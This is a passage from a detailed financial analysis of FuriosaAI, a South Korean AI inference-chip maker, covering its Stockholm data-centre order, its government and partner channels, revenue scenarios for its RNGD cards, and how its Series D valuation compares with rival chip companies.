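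FuriosaAI told the Korean press that it would supply more than 8,800 cards. On its website, it was less definite, describing a "project framework" and saying that the partners still had to complete technical validation, software integration and supply planning before the first installation. A buyer that has not finished validating a chip can still reduce or cancel its order.

The first 2 megawatts should open in early 2027, followed by another 8 later that year. The partners have not given dates for the last 5 megawatts or for delivery of the cards, but the first 1,800 cards would have to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 for the site to open on time.

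The full 8,800 cards equal 44% of FuriosaAI's production target for 2026, or 22% of the one for 2027. The first percentage overstates how much 2026 sales depend on Stockholm, because FuriosaAI can deliver at most the first phase that year. If the partners spread the later cards evenly across the remaining 13 megawatts, the deliveries would look like this:

| Phase | Power | Cards | Share of annual production target |
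|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 2 MW | 1,800 | 9% of 2026, if delivered that year |
| Later in 2027 | 8 MW | About 4,300 | 11% of 2027 |
| No date | 5 MW | About 2,700 | Unknown |

Stockholm would then take at most about 6,100 of the roughly 60,000 cards that FuriosaAI plans to make in 2026 and 2027. Even if the project goes perfectly, the company has to find other buyers for the remaining 90% or so. A cancellation would still hurt, since no other customer has published how many cards it will buy.

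FuriosaAI's announcement did not name a lender or investor for the project, or specify whether I/ONX or Velox would pay for the cards. At a rough industry cost of $10 million a megawatt, the building with its power and cooling equipment would cost about $150 million, excluding the chips. Velox plans to rent out the computing power, so it will earn little until it has tenants. If they arrive slowly, the obvious savings would come from the later phases, which contain about 80% of the RNGD cards.

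The construction schedule may already have slipped. Data Center Map's *Velox DCI Stockholm* lists groundbreaking for early 2026, but FuriosaAI wrote in August that Velox had "recently" broken ground. The opening date remained early 2027, which would leave less time to build.

RNGD will also share the Stockholm site with GPUs. At 180 watts each, 8,800 cards would draw about 1.6 megawatts, or 11% of the planned capacity. FuriosaAI's own servers use about twice the cards' rated power, which would raise the total to 3.3 megawatts, or 22%. The GPUs will handle training and other work and will probably use most of the electricity. The project therefore tests whether operators will buy RNGD alongside GPUs, which is an easier sale than persuading them to replace GPUs entirely.

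### Trial sites and partners

FuriosaAI is paying for some of the places where it demonstrates its products to potential customers. In July, FuriosaAI (2026) announced that it was installing servers at a Lisbon data centre run by Equinix, a large data-centre operator, so that European companies could test them. Equinix did not announce a purchase. In February, Paik said the company was building reference data centres in South Korea, the United States, Portugal and Malaysia for customers to test its products, according to KoreaTechDesk.

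Staff at the Singapore subsidiary will similarly support customers from the first technical tests through to commercial installation, 권 reports. Addison Chi, vice-president of sales for Asia-Pacific, leads the office. FuriosaAI also has offices near potential customers in Silicon Valley and Lisbon.

ASUS, which assembles the cards, is harder to classify because it is mainly a supplier. In September, Paik discussed extending the partnership from cards to wider AI infrastructure (권, 2026, *퓨리오사AI "에이수스와 NPU 카드 넘어 AI 인프라로 협력 확대"*). ASUS sells servers around the world, so it could offer RNGD to customers that FuriosaAI's small sales team would not reach. The companies have not announced a purchase by ASUS.

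Acryl, a listed Korean company that builds AI infrastructure for businesses, signed a cooperation agreement with FuriosaAI in August. They plan to combine Korean AI models with Korean chips, according to Edaily's *아크릴, 퓨리오사AI와 '한국형 AI 풀스택' 구축 나선다* (2026). Such an agreement can lead to sales if Acryl's customers choose the combined product, but it does not commit anyone to buy chips.

### The government as a customer

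The South Korean government helps FuriosaAI mainly as an investor. The $280 million from the National Growth Fund pays for shares, so it does not count as revenue. If public bodies bought the RNGD card, FuriosaAI would earn revenue and could show foreign customers that the card worked in demanding organisations.

FuriosaAI reaches those buyers mainly through SysOne, a Korean IT infrastructure company. By February, SysOne had signed an agreement to distribute RNGD cards and servers to government institutions preparing to run AI models, according to KoreaTechDesk. Such agreements normally let a company sell a product without requiring it to buy a particular amount. SysOne will also keep part of the price, so FuriosaAI will earn less on each card than the government pays.

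Public contracts can be valuable because they often last for years, but they are slow to win. KoreaTechDesk says they involve procurement cycles, compliance standards and long-term service commitments. A ministry that likes RNGD in a test may have to wait for the next annual budget to buy any.

The government also promotes Korean NPUs to private buyers. On 20 August 2026 the science ministry announced that it had met Korean AI chip companies to discuss expanding the market for their products. Participants called for a shift from infrastructure built around GPUs to an open system, according to *국산 NPU업계 “개방형 AI 인프라 생태계 구축해야”* (정, 2026). Customers could then combine chips from several makers more easily, which would weaken one of Nvidia's main advantages.

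However, the ministry had already signed a memorandum in July with AMD, an American company and Nvidia's largest rival in data-centre GPUs. An open system would help AMD too. It already has large customers and a wide range of chips, so it might win much of the business that Nvidia lost.

The National Growth Fund plans to provide 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) for AI-related industries in 2027, but that figure is a poor guide to FuriosaAI's future orders. A loan for a new data centre helps FuriosaAI only if the owner chooses RNGD chips, and the Hyundai company that the fund backed is buying GPUs.

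Trade rules may also limit how far the government can favour a Korean chip. South Korea belongs to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which generally requires the public bodies it covers to treat bidders from other member countries the same as domestic ones in large contracts. South Korea kept an exception for contracts reserved for small and medium-sized companies, which could help FuriosaAI or a small distributor, but large contracts will often have to go to open competition.

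### Revenue of 5.7 billion won in 2025

FuriosaAI had revenue of 5.7 billion won (about $4.3 million) in 2025, according to ETNews' *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (2026). The article gives the revenue of two Korean competitors for the same year:

| Company | 2025 revenue | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | 32 billion won | $24 million |
| FuriosaAI | 5.7 billion won | $4.3 million |
| DeepX | 3.3 billion won | $2.5 million |

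Rebellions earned more than five times as much as FuriosaAI in 2025. But RNGD did not enter mass production until January 2026, so FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue mostly came before it had a language-model chip to sell in volume. The 2026 accounts will be a much better test of demand. FuriosaAI has not announced its revenue for any part of that year.

Tae Yoon-seon of KB Securities said that FuriosaAI's revenue was modest and that the company was still losing money in June 2026, according to Financial News, which did not report the size of the loss.

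FuriosaAI had raised about 340 billion won ($258 million) before the Series D, according to Financial News. Unless it also borrowed heavily, its spending from 2017 to early 2026 can't have exceeded its sales by much more than that, which averages about 38 billion won ($29 million) a year. Recent spending was probably well above the average, because the company had few staff and no chips to manufacture in its early years.

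A company's operating loss also differs from the cash it uses. If FuriosaAI pays $40 million for cards it hasn't sold yet, its bank balance falls by $40 million. The cards count as inventory, so buying them does not add to the loss unless their value falls. A company increasing production can therefore use up its cash faster than it records losses.

The Series D removed that danger for now. Going by the payment dates, FuriosaAI had probably received most of the money by the time it announced the round. It now has some time to increase sales before it lists on the stock market. ETNews reports that the company is aiming to list in the second half of 2028, which would let it show investors full accounts for 2026 and 2027.

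### Revenue from 20,000 or 40,000 cards

FuriosaAI doesn't publish a price for RNGD, so any revenue forecast depends on an assumed price. A reasonable high figure is $15,000, close to the price at which RNGD would match the RTX PRO 6000's value for money. A low figure of $5,000 allows for a large discount to attract buyers but still exceeds the estimated cost of making the card.

| Cards sold | Revenue at $5,000 each | Revenue at $15,000 each |
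|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (first Stockholm phase) | $9 million (12 billion won) | $27 million (36 billion won) |
| 8,800 (all of Stockholm) | $44 million (58 billion won) | $132 million (174 billion won) |
| 20,000 (2026 production target) | $100 million (132 billion won) | $300 million (396 billion won) |
| 40,000 (2027 production target) | $200 million (264 billion won) | $600 million (792 billion won) |

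At the low price, the first Stockholm phase alone would bring in twice FuriosaAI's total 2025 revenue, and selling 20,000 cards would bring in 23 times its 2025 revenue. Growth of that size is possible for a company that has only just started mass production, but the known customers don't yet account for it. FuriosaAI would need about 11 orders the size of the first Stockholm phase to sell 20,000 cards.

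The price affects profit even more than revenue. Each card would cost an estimated $2,780 to produce in 2027, so FuriosaAI would keep $2,220 from a card sold at $5,000 and $12,220 from one sold at $15,000. If it sold all 40,000, it would have $89 million left at the lower price or $489 million at the higher one to pay for staff, software, offices and Gen 3.

Gen 3 alone could cost $300 million to $400 million, as estimated above, or $150 million to $200 million a year over two years. To cover that from RNGD sales, FuriosaAI would have to sell about 12,000 to 16,000 cards a year at the high price, or 68,000 to 90,000 at the low one. It doesn't plan to make that many in 2027, so at the low price it would have to keep spending the Series D money even if it sold every card.

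A few large buyers could push the price towards the low end. If FuriosaAI took $1,000 off each card for Stockholm, the 8,800 cards would bring in $8.8 million less, about twice the company's 2025 revenue. It might still accept the lower price, because a working data centre in Europe could persuade other operators to buy. But later customers would ask for the same discount if they found out.

Selling complete servers would increase FuriosaAI's revenue per card, but much of the extra money would go to the suppliers of the other parts. A rise in revenue from servers would therefore add less to profit than the same rise from cards.

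### From finished card to sale

FuriosaAI could meet its production target and still have much lower revenue than the table suggests. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the product, so a card that ASUS finishes in December may reach its buyer in January and count towards the next year's revenue. Cards at FuriosaAI's own trial sites do not count as sales.

Here is an invented example for 2026:

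| Cards | Number |
|---|---|
| Finished during the year | 20,000 |
| Finished in December and not yet delivered | 2,500 |
| Waiting for customers to complete their tests | 4,000 |
| Installed at FuriosaAI's trial sites | 500 |
| Kept as replacements for faulty cards | 400 |
| Sold during the year | 12,600 |

Revenue would be $63 million instead of $100 million at the low price, and $189 million instead of $300 million at the high one. Most of the missing revenue would come later if the customers completed their tests and bought the cards. If they chose another chip, FuriosaAI would have to find new buyers for aging cards.

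Customer testing is probably the slowest step. Fourteen months passed between LG announcing its result and the first report of commercial use, which may be unusually long because cards were in short supply at first. But a company that started testing RNGD through the new Singapore office in September 2026 could easily take until mid-2027 to place a large order. It has to check the accuracy of its models and the speed of its services, then train staff to run a second kind of hardware.

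A FuriosaAI representative told 이 that many chip companies had developed good technology and then failed to expand their market.

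## How the valuation rose from $735 million to $2.9 billion

Investors valued FuriosaAI at $2.9 billion (3.8 trillion won) in its Series D. Fifteen months earlier, they had valued it at $735 million (1 trillion won), shortly after it turned down a slightly higher offer for the whole company.

### From the Meta offer to the Series D

FuriosaAI raised little money in its first seven years. Its rounds from seed to Series C together brought in about as much as the 170 billion won bridge round of July 2025, according to Wowtale. The early money included 14 billion won (about $11 million) in 2021 from a fund set up under the state's New Deal Fund programme, Asia Business Daily reports.

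| Date | Event | Value before new cash | Value after new cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | FuriosaAI refuses Meta's reported offer | $800 million (1.2 trillion won) | |
| July 2025 | Series C bridge, $125 million | $610 million (830 billion won) | $735 million (1 trillion won) |
| October 2026 | Series D, $620 million | $2.28 billion (2.98 trillion won) | $2.9 billion (3.8 trillion won) |

The won figure for Meta's offer comes from Financial News. Converted at the exchange rate of the time, it roughly matches the $800 million in other reports.

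Refusing Meta's offer at first looked financially worse for FuriosaAI's shareholders than accepting it. A shareholder with 1% of the company in March 2025 would have received about $8 million if Meta had paid the same price for every share. At the price bridge investors paid in July, those shares were worth $6.1 million. Part of the gap is normal, because a buyer usually pays extra for control of a company. By October 2026 the shares were worth about $19 million, even though the bridge round had reduced the shareholder's stake to 0.83%. However, Meta was offering money in 2025, while the $19 million is only a paper value until the shareholder finds a buyer or FuriosaAI lists.

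### Taking the quadrupling apart

Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that FuriosaAI's valuation had quadrupled. The headline is accurate, since $2.9 billion is 3.9 times $735 million. However, the $2.9 billion includes the $620 million of new cash. Without that cash, FuriosaAI was worth $2.28 billion, so the existing owners' gain is the rise from $735 million to $2.28 billion.

| Series D value compared with July 2025 | In dollars | In won |
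|---|---|---|
| Including the new cash | 3.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Excluding the new cash | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |

The won column measures the rise more accurately because FuriosaAI said in its July 2025 announcement that its dollar figures were approximate conversions of transactions in won. The columns differ slightly because the won was about 3% stronger in October 2026 than in July 2025.

The exchange rate matters more if investors agreed on the price in the spring, when the won was weak. In late March, Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026) converted won at about 1,510 to the dollar, compared with about 1,320 in FuriosaAI's October announcement. At the March rate, 3.8 trillion won was worth $2.5 billion, or 3.4 times the July 2025 valuation. The won has since held its gains, and The Korea Herald used a rate of about 1,325 on 1 December.

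If FuriosaAI issued new shares for the whole $620 million, the Series D investors own about 21% of the company, and the National Growth Fund owns just under 10%. In that case, the bridge investors' combined stake fell from 17% to about 13%, and earlier shareholders' combined stake fell from 83% to 65%.

Korea Development Bank paid 30 billion won for about 3% of FuriosaAI in the bridge round. The Series D reduced that stake to 2.4%, but at the new price it is worth about 89 billion won ($68 million).

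These percentages would change only slightly if some existing holders had sold shares in the round. FuriosaAI's legal notices covered up to 722 billion won of new shares. If the investors bought the round's other 98 billion won of shares from existing holders, the new shares would make up 19% of the company. Its value before the new cash would be 3.08 trillion won, or 3.1 times its July 2025 value in won.

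### When investors agreed on the price

On 20 June, four months before the round closed, Financial News reported a KB Securities estimate that FuriosaAI was worth about 3 trillion won before the investment and would be worth 3.8 trillion won after it. The final figures were 2.98 trillion and 3.8 trillion won.

The first payment date for FuriosaAI's new shares was 8 July, so investors had almost certainly agreed on the price by then. They may have agreed on it by 28 May, when the National Growth Fund's committee approved its 370 billion won investment.

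Korean private investors seem to have offered money before the state committed any. On 21 April, Asia Business Daily reported that FuriosaAI had confirmed about 400 billion won ($303 million) of investment demand in South Korea and was starting to close the round. The newspaper said the National Growth Fund invests only in companies that have already secured enough private capital. A person familiar with the matter said the fund and Korea Development Bank were considering supplying nearly half of the total once the private money was confirmed.

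This makes it less likely that the state simply chose a price and everyone else followed. But confirmed demand is weaker than a signed contract, and in June KB Securities still described the private half as money that FuriosaAI was expected to raise. The private investors also had good reason to expect state money, because the fund had just backed Rebellions, and they might have paid less for a company without state support.

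FuriosaAI has not said who negotiated the price. In most rounds, the lead investor proposes the price and the smaller investors accept or decline. 전 describes the National Growth Fund as the lead investor in this round, so the fund probably had the most influence on the price.

Korea Development Bank had interests on more than one side of the deal. It runs the fund's secretariat and has owned FuriosaAI shares since the Series A. A high price raised the value of the bank's existing stake but meant that the fund received fewer shares for its money. If the price was 10% too high, the fund overpaid by about 34 billion won ($25 million), while the bank's shares from the bridge round gained about 8 billion won ($6 million) on paper. Unless the bank's older holdings are much larger, the state as a whole had more to lose from a high price than to gain.

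The other institution is Mirae Asset, whose securities company advised FuriosaAI on the round. The Investor reports that Mirae Asset Financial Group also invested 300 billion won in Rebellions in March, as the anchor investor in Rebellions' own round. A high price for FuriosaAI makes that investment look better too. Mirae Asset therefore had little reason to argue that Korean AI chip companies were overpriced, though there is no evidence that this affected its advice.

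The foreign investors paid $110 million for less than 4% of FuriosaAI. If they joined after June, they accepted a price that Korean institutions had already agreed to. In that case, their investment is still some evidence that the price was reasonable, since they could have refused it, but it is weaker evidence than if they had negotiated the price themselves.

### Production, customers and the state

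RNGD's mass production removed a serious risk. Many chip startups never get an advanced chip into volume production, and FuriosaAI had not done so by July 2025. If investors at the time saw a 60% chance that it would, and thought the company would be almost worthless if it failed, reaching mass production would have raised its value by about two-thirds, even if sales forecasts stayed the same. For mass production alone to triple the value, investors would have had to put the chance at only one in three. That seems too low for a company that had made working chips more than a year earlier and had just passed LG's test.

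New customers explain less of the increase than the October announcement suggests, because most of the customer news came after the price was set. By June, LG had tested RNGD, and Financial News was calling Samsung SDS a new customer. The Samsung SDS rental service, the Stockholm project, LG's commercial use and the Daum service became public later. Investors may have known about some of these deals in advance, since companies usually tell them about ongoing sales talks. If so, they were paying for contracts that could still have fallen through.

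The state's money probably had a larger effect. It nearly doubled the amount available for the round and lowered the risk that FuriosaAI would run out of cash before Gen 3. The company is worth more with the money to pay for its next chip, even if the government never becomes a customer.

In April, ETNews reported that the state-backed National Growth Fund's move into AI chips had led to a revaluation of Korean chip designers in general. It said DeepX, HyperAccel and Mobilint were being discussed at valuations of several hundred billion won. Four months later, investors valued DeepX at more than 3 trillion won.

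The state's effect on prices is therefore hard to separate from the worldwide rise in the value of inference-chip companies.

### What investors paid for other chip companies

The table compares FuriosaAI with two Korean and three American companies. The third column gives the valuation in dollars at the time of each deal. The fourth shows how much the valuation had risen since the company's previous priced round, excluding new cash. The last column uses won, so exchange rates don't distort it.

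| Company | Date | Valuation | Rise excluding new cash | Valuation ÷ 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | October 2026 | $2.9 billion | 3.1 times | About 670 |
| Rebellions | March 2026 | $2.25 billion | 1.3 times | About 110 |
| DeepX | August 2026 | $2.2 billion | About 4 times | About 950 |
| SambaNova | June 2026, in talks | $10 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cerebras | February 2026 | $23 billion | 2.7 times | Not compared |
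| Groq | September 2025 | $6.9 billion | 2.2 times | Unknown |

Rebellions is the closest comparison because it also designs data-centre inference chips in South Korea and received money from the National Growth Fund. It was worth $1.4 billion in September 2025, when it raised $250 million from investors including the British chip designer Arm, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025). By March 2026 it was worth 3.4 trillion won, or 2.76 trillion won excluding the new investment. Measured in won, its existing shares had gained about 40% in six months.

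In 2025, investors valued FuriosaAI at about half as much as Rebellions. A year later they valued it 12% higher than Rebellions, although Rebellions had more than five times its revenue. A general rise in chip valuations can't explain why FuriosaAI overtook its closest competitor. RNGD's mass production probably explains part of the shift. The July 2025 price may also have been low, because FuriosaAI had just turned down Meta and needed money to start production, which weakened its bargaining position.

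Rebellions' valuation was probably also a starting point for FuriosaAI's negotiations. FuriosaAI's pre-money valuation was only 8% higher than the one Rebellions had obtained about two months before the fund's committee approved the FuriosaAI investment. The fund had just bought shares in Rebellions, another Korean inference-chip company, at a valuation of 2.76 trillion won, so it would have found it hard to argue that FuriosaAI, Rebellions' main rival, was worth half as much.

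If Rebellions' 40% gain is a fair measure of the market, and mass production added two-thirds to FuriosaAI's value, together they explain a rise of about 2.3 times, compared with the actual 3.0 times. New customers, the Broadcom partnership and the state's larger contribution would have to account for the rest. The calculation is rough because Rebellions also made progress during those six months, and the two-thirds figure is based on an invented 60% chance.

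DeepX's valuation rose even faster, but on very little new investment. *DeepX hits $2.2bn on chips that run AI outside the data centre* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first part of its round raised only about $29 million, all from existing shareholders. They bought 1.3% of the company, which raised the value of the shares they already owned. *韩国AI芯片初创公司DeepX融资估值暴涨至22亿美元* (界面, 2026) gives the valuation as 3.14 trillion won. DeepX makes chips for robots and other devices, so it hardly competes with FuriosaAI, and its valuation is better evidence of enthusiasm for Korean AI chips than of what a data-centre chip company is worth.

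SambaNova's $10 billion figure is even weaker evidence. The company was still discussing the round in June, and Hess attributes the fundraising plan to Lip-Bu Tan, SambaNova's executive chairman, who had good reason to mention a high figure while looking for investors.

Cerebras, an American company that makes wafer-sized processors, announced a valuation of $8.1 billion in September 2025 and $23 billion in February 2026. This rise shows that investors' appetite was growing quickly just as FuriosaAI began looking for money. Cerebras also had revenue of $136.4 million in the first half of 2024, according to its listing documents from that year. The $8.1 billion valuation was about 30 times that revenue, annualized.

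Groq announced a funding round in September 2025 that valued it at $6.9 billion, up from $2.8 billion in August 2024. Infinitum, now FuriosaAI's largest foreign investor, already backed Groq and invested again in that round. Three months later, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation. When Infinitum considered FuriosaAI, it had therefore just seen how much a large chip company would pay for inference technology.

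These companies could all be overpriced, so their valuations don't prove that FuriosaAI's is right. The comparison also leaves out companies that failed or could not raise money. Graphcore, a British AI chip startup, reached a valuation of about $2.8 billion in 2020, close to FuriosaAI's today. It struggled to win customers from Nvidia, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million.

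### The price against possible sales

The valuation is 670 times 2025 revenue, mainly because FuriosaAI had almost nothing to sell that year. The valuation makes more sense when compared with what the company could earn from RNGD. The table uses the two card prices assumed in the revenue forecasts above, $5,000 and $15,000.

| Cards sold in a year | Valuation ÷ revenue at $5,000 | Valuation ÷ revenue at $15,000 |
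|---|---|---|
| 12,600 (the invented example for 2026) | 46 | 15 |
| 20,000 (2026 production target) | 29 | 10 |
| 40,000 (2027 production target) | 15 | 5 |

If FuriosaAI sold 20,000 cards at the low price, its valuation would be about 29 times revenue, close to the estimate for Cerebras in 2025. If it sold its entire 2027 output at the high price, the ratio would be five, which would be cheap for a company growing that quickly. Subtracting the $620 million of new cash from the valuation lowers every ratio by about a fifth, but FuriosaAI intends to spend that cash.

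At 40,000 cards a year, FuriosaAI would need to charge about $6,500 to $7,800 per card to cover the estimated cost of production and Gen 3, before paying its staff. At $15,000 per card, it would have roughly $290 million to $340 million a year left for everything else, and the $2.9 billion valuation would be nine or ten times that amount.

The investors who saw FuriosaAI's contracts knew what customers were paying. Outsiders don't, so they can't tell whether the company is cheap or expensive.

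### Did they pay too much?

Sceptics can point to the small share of the money that came from investors with no public mandate or earlier stake. Mirae Asset contributed almost half of Rebellions' round, but FuriosaAI named no private investor that contributed a comparable share. Its largest private backers each supplied a few per cent of the round, which a large fund could afford to lose.

On 30 November, after the round had closed, 이데일리 reported growing doubts that FuriosaAI's and Rebellions' valuations could rise much further. The two companies had received about 40% of the state fund's direct-investment approvals. If state support was the main reason prices rose, the next investors will have to pay a higher price without the same help, because the fund can't keep putting so much of its money into two companies.

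The preferred shares may also make the valuation look higher than it is. Suppose FuriosaAI either succeeds and is worth $6 billion, or fails and sells itself for $600 million, like Graphcore. If all shares have equal rights, an investor needs to believe the chance of success is at least 43% to invest at a $2.9 billion valuation.

FuriosaAI has not disclosed whether its investors have the right to get their money back first in a sale. If the Series D investors have that right, they would collect the whole $600 million if the company fails, and lose only $20 million. They would then break even with a 3% chance of success. However, earlier investors may have a claim to some of the same money.

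One argument for the higher valuation is that the July 2025 valuation was low, below what Meta had offered for FuriosaAI and far below Rebellions' valuation. FuriosaAI has since put RNGD into mass production and signed up Broadcom for its next chip. The $620 million also makes success more likely, because Gen 3 would have been almost impossible to pay for with the money FuriosaAI had before. And if Nvidia thought Groq's technology was worth about $20 billion, a large company might one day pay several billion for FuriosaAI's.

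The comparison with Groq is weaker than it looks, because Groq had more than two million developers using its service and Nvidia also recruited its founder and other senior staff. FuriosaAI has already turned down one takeover, and *FuriosaAI Rejects Big Tech Path, Builds Independent Road to 2027 IPO* (Kim, 2026) describes independence as the company's strategy. A sale to a foreign company would also be politically difficult because the state is FuriosaAI's largest new investor. Investors therefore have to rely mainly on a stock market listing to get their money back.

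The valuation is high but defensible on the public evidence. FuriosaAI could justify it by selling most of its 2027 output at well above $5,000 a card. If it can't, the valuation depends almost entirely on Gen 3, for which there are no samples yet.

### What a listing would have to show

FuriosaAI's expected listing has slipped from 2027, the date SiliconANGLE gave in January, to the second half of 2028. According to ETNews, FuriosaAI, Rebellions and DeepX all decided to raise private money before listing. They hope that production records, more customers and better earnings will bring them higher valuations when they list.

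With accounts for 2026 and 2027, investors could see whether doubling output had doubled sales. They could also see whether the first Gen 3 samples, due in the first half of 2028, worked.

Rebellions' stock market listing could test FuriosaAI's valuation before then. ETNews reports that Rebellions, which had been expected to list in 2026, now plans to do so in the first half of 2027. If the market valued Rebellions at 20 times its annual revenue, for example, FuriosaAI would need revenue of $145 million to be worth $2.9 billion at the same multiple. It would have to sell 29,000 cards at $5,000 each, or fewer than 10,000 at $15,000.

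For the Series D investors to earn 25% a year over two years, FuriosaAI would have to be worth about $4.5 billion when it listed, not counting any new shares. At a valuation of ten times revenue, it would need annual sales of $450 million. That would mean selling 30,000 cards at $15,000 each, or 90,000 at $5,000 each, which is more than twice its 2027 production target.

FuriosaAI doesn't need to make a profit to list. Since 2021 the Korea Exchange has let companies worth at least 1 trillion won ($758 million) list on its main market based on market value alone. Persuading investors will be harder. Fadu, a Korean fabless chip company that designs controllers for storage drives, listed in August 2023 at a valuation of about 1.5 trillion won after forecasting revenue of about 120 billion won for the year. Three months later it disclosed that it had almost no revenue in the second and third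 quarters, and its shares collapsed.

Investors who remember Fadu will probably ask FuriosaAI for signed orders as well as forecasts. They will want to know how many cards customers have paid for, the average price, and the largest buyer's share of revenue. Repeat orders would be especially persuasive, because a company that buys a second batch of RNGD cards has seen how the first one performs.

FuriosaAI may also need to raise money for Gen 3 production when it lists. If it sold $500 million of new shares at a valuation of $4.5 billion including that cash, the Series D investors' stake would fall from 21% to 19%. Their shares would be worth about $855 million, a gain of 38% over two years instead of the 56% they would earn without the new shares. FuriosaAI would have to list at about $5 billion for them to earn 56%.
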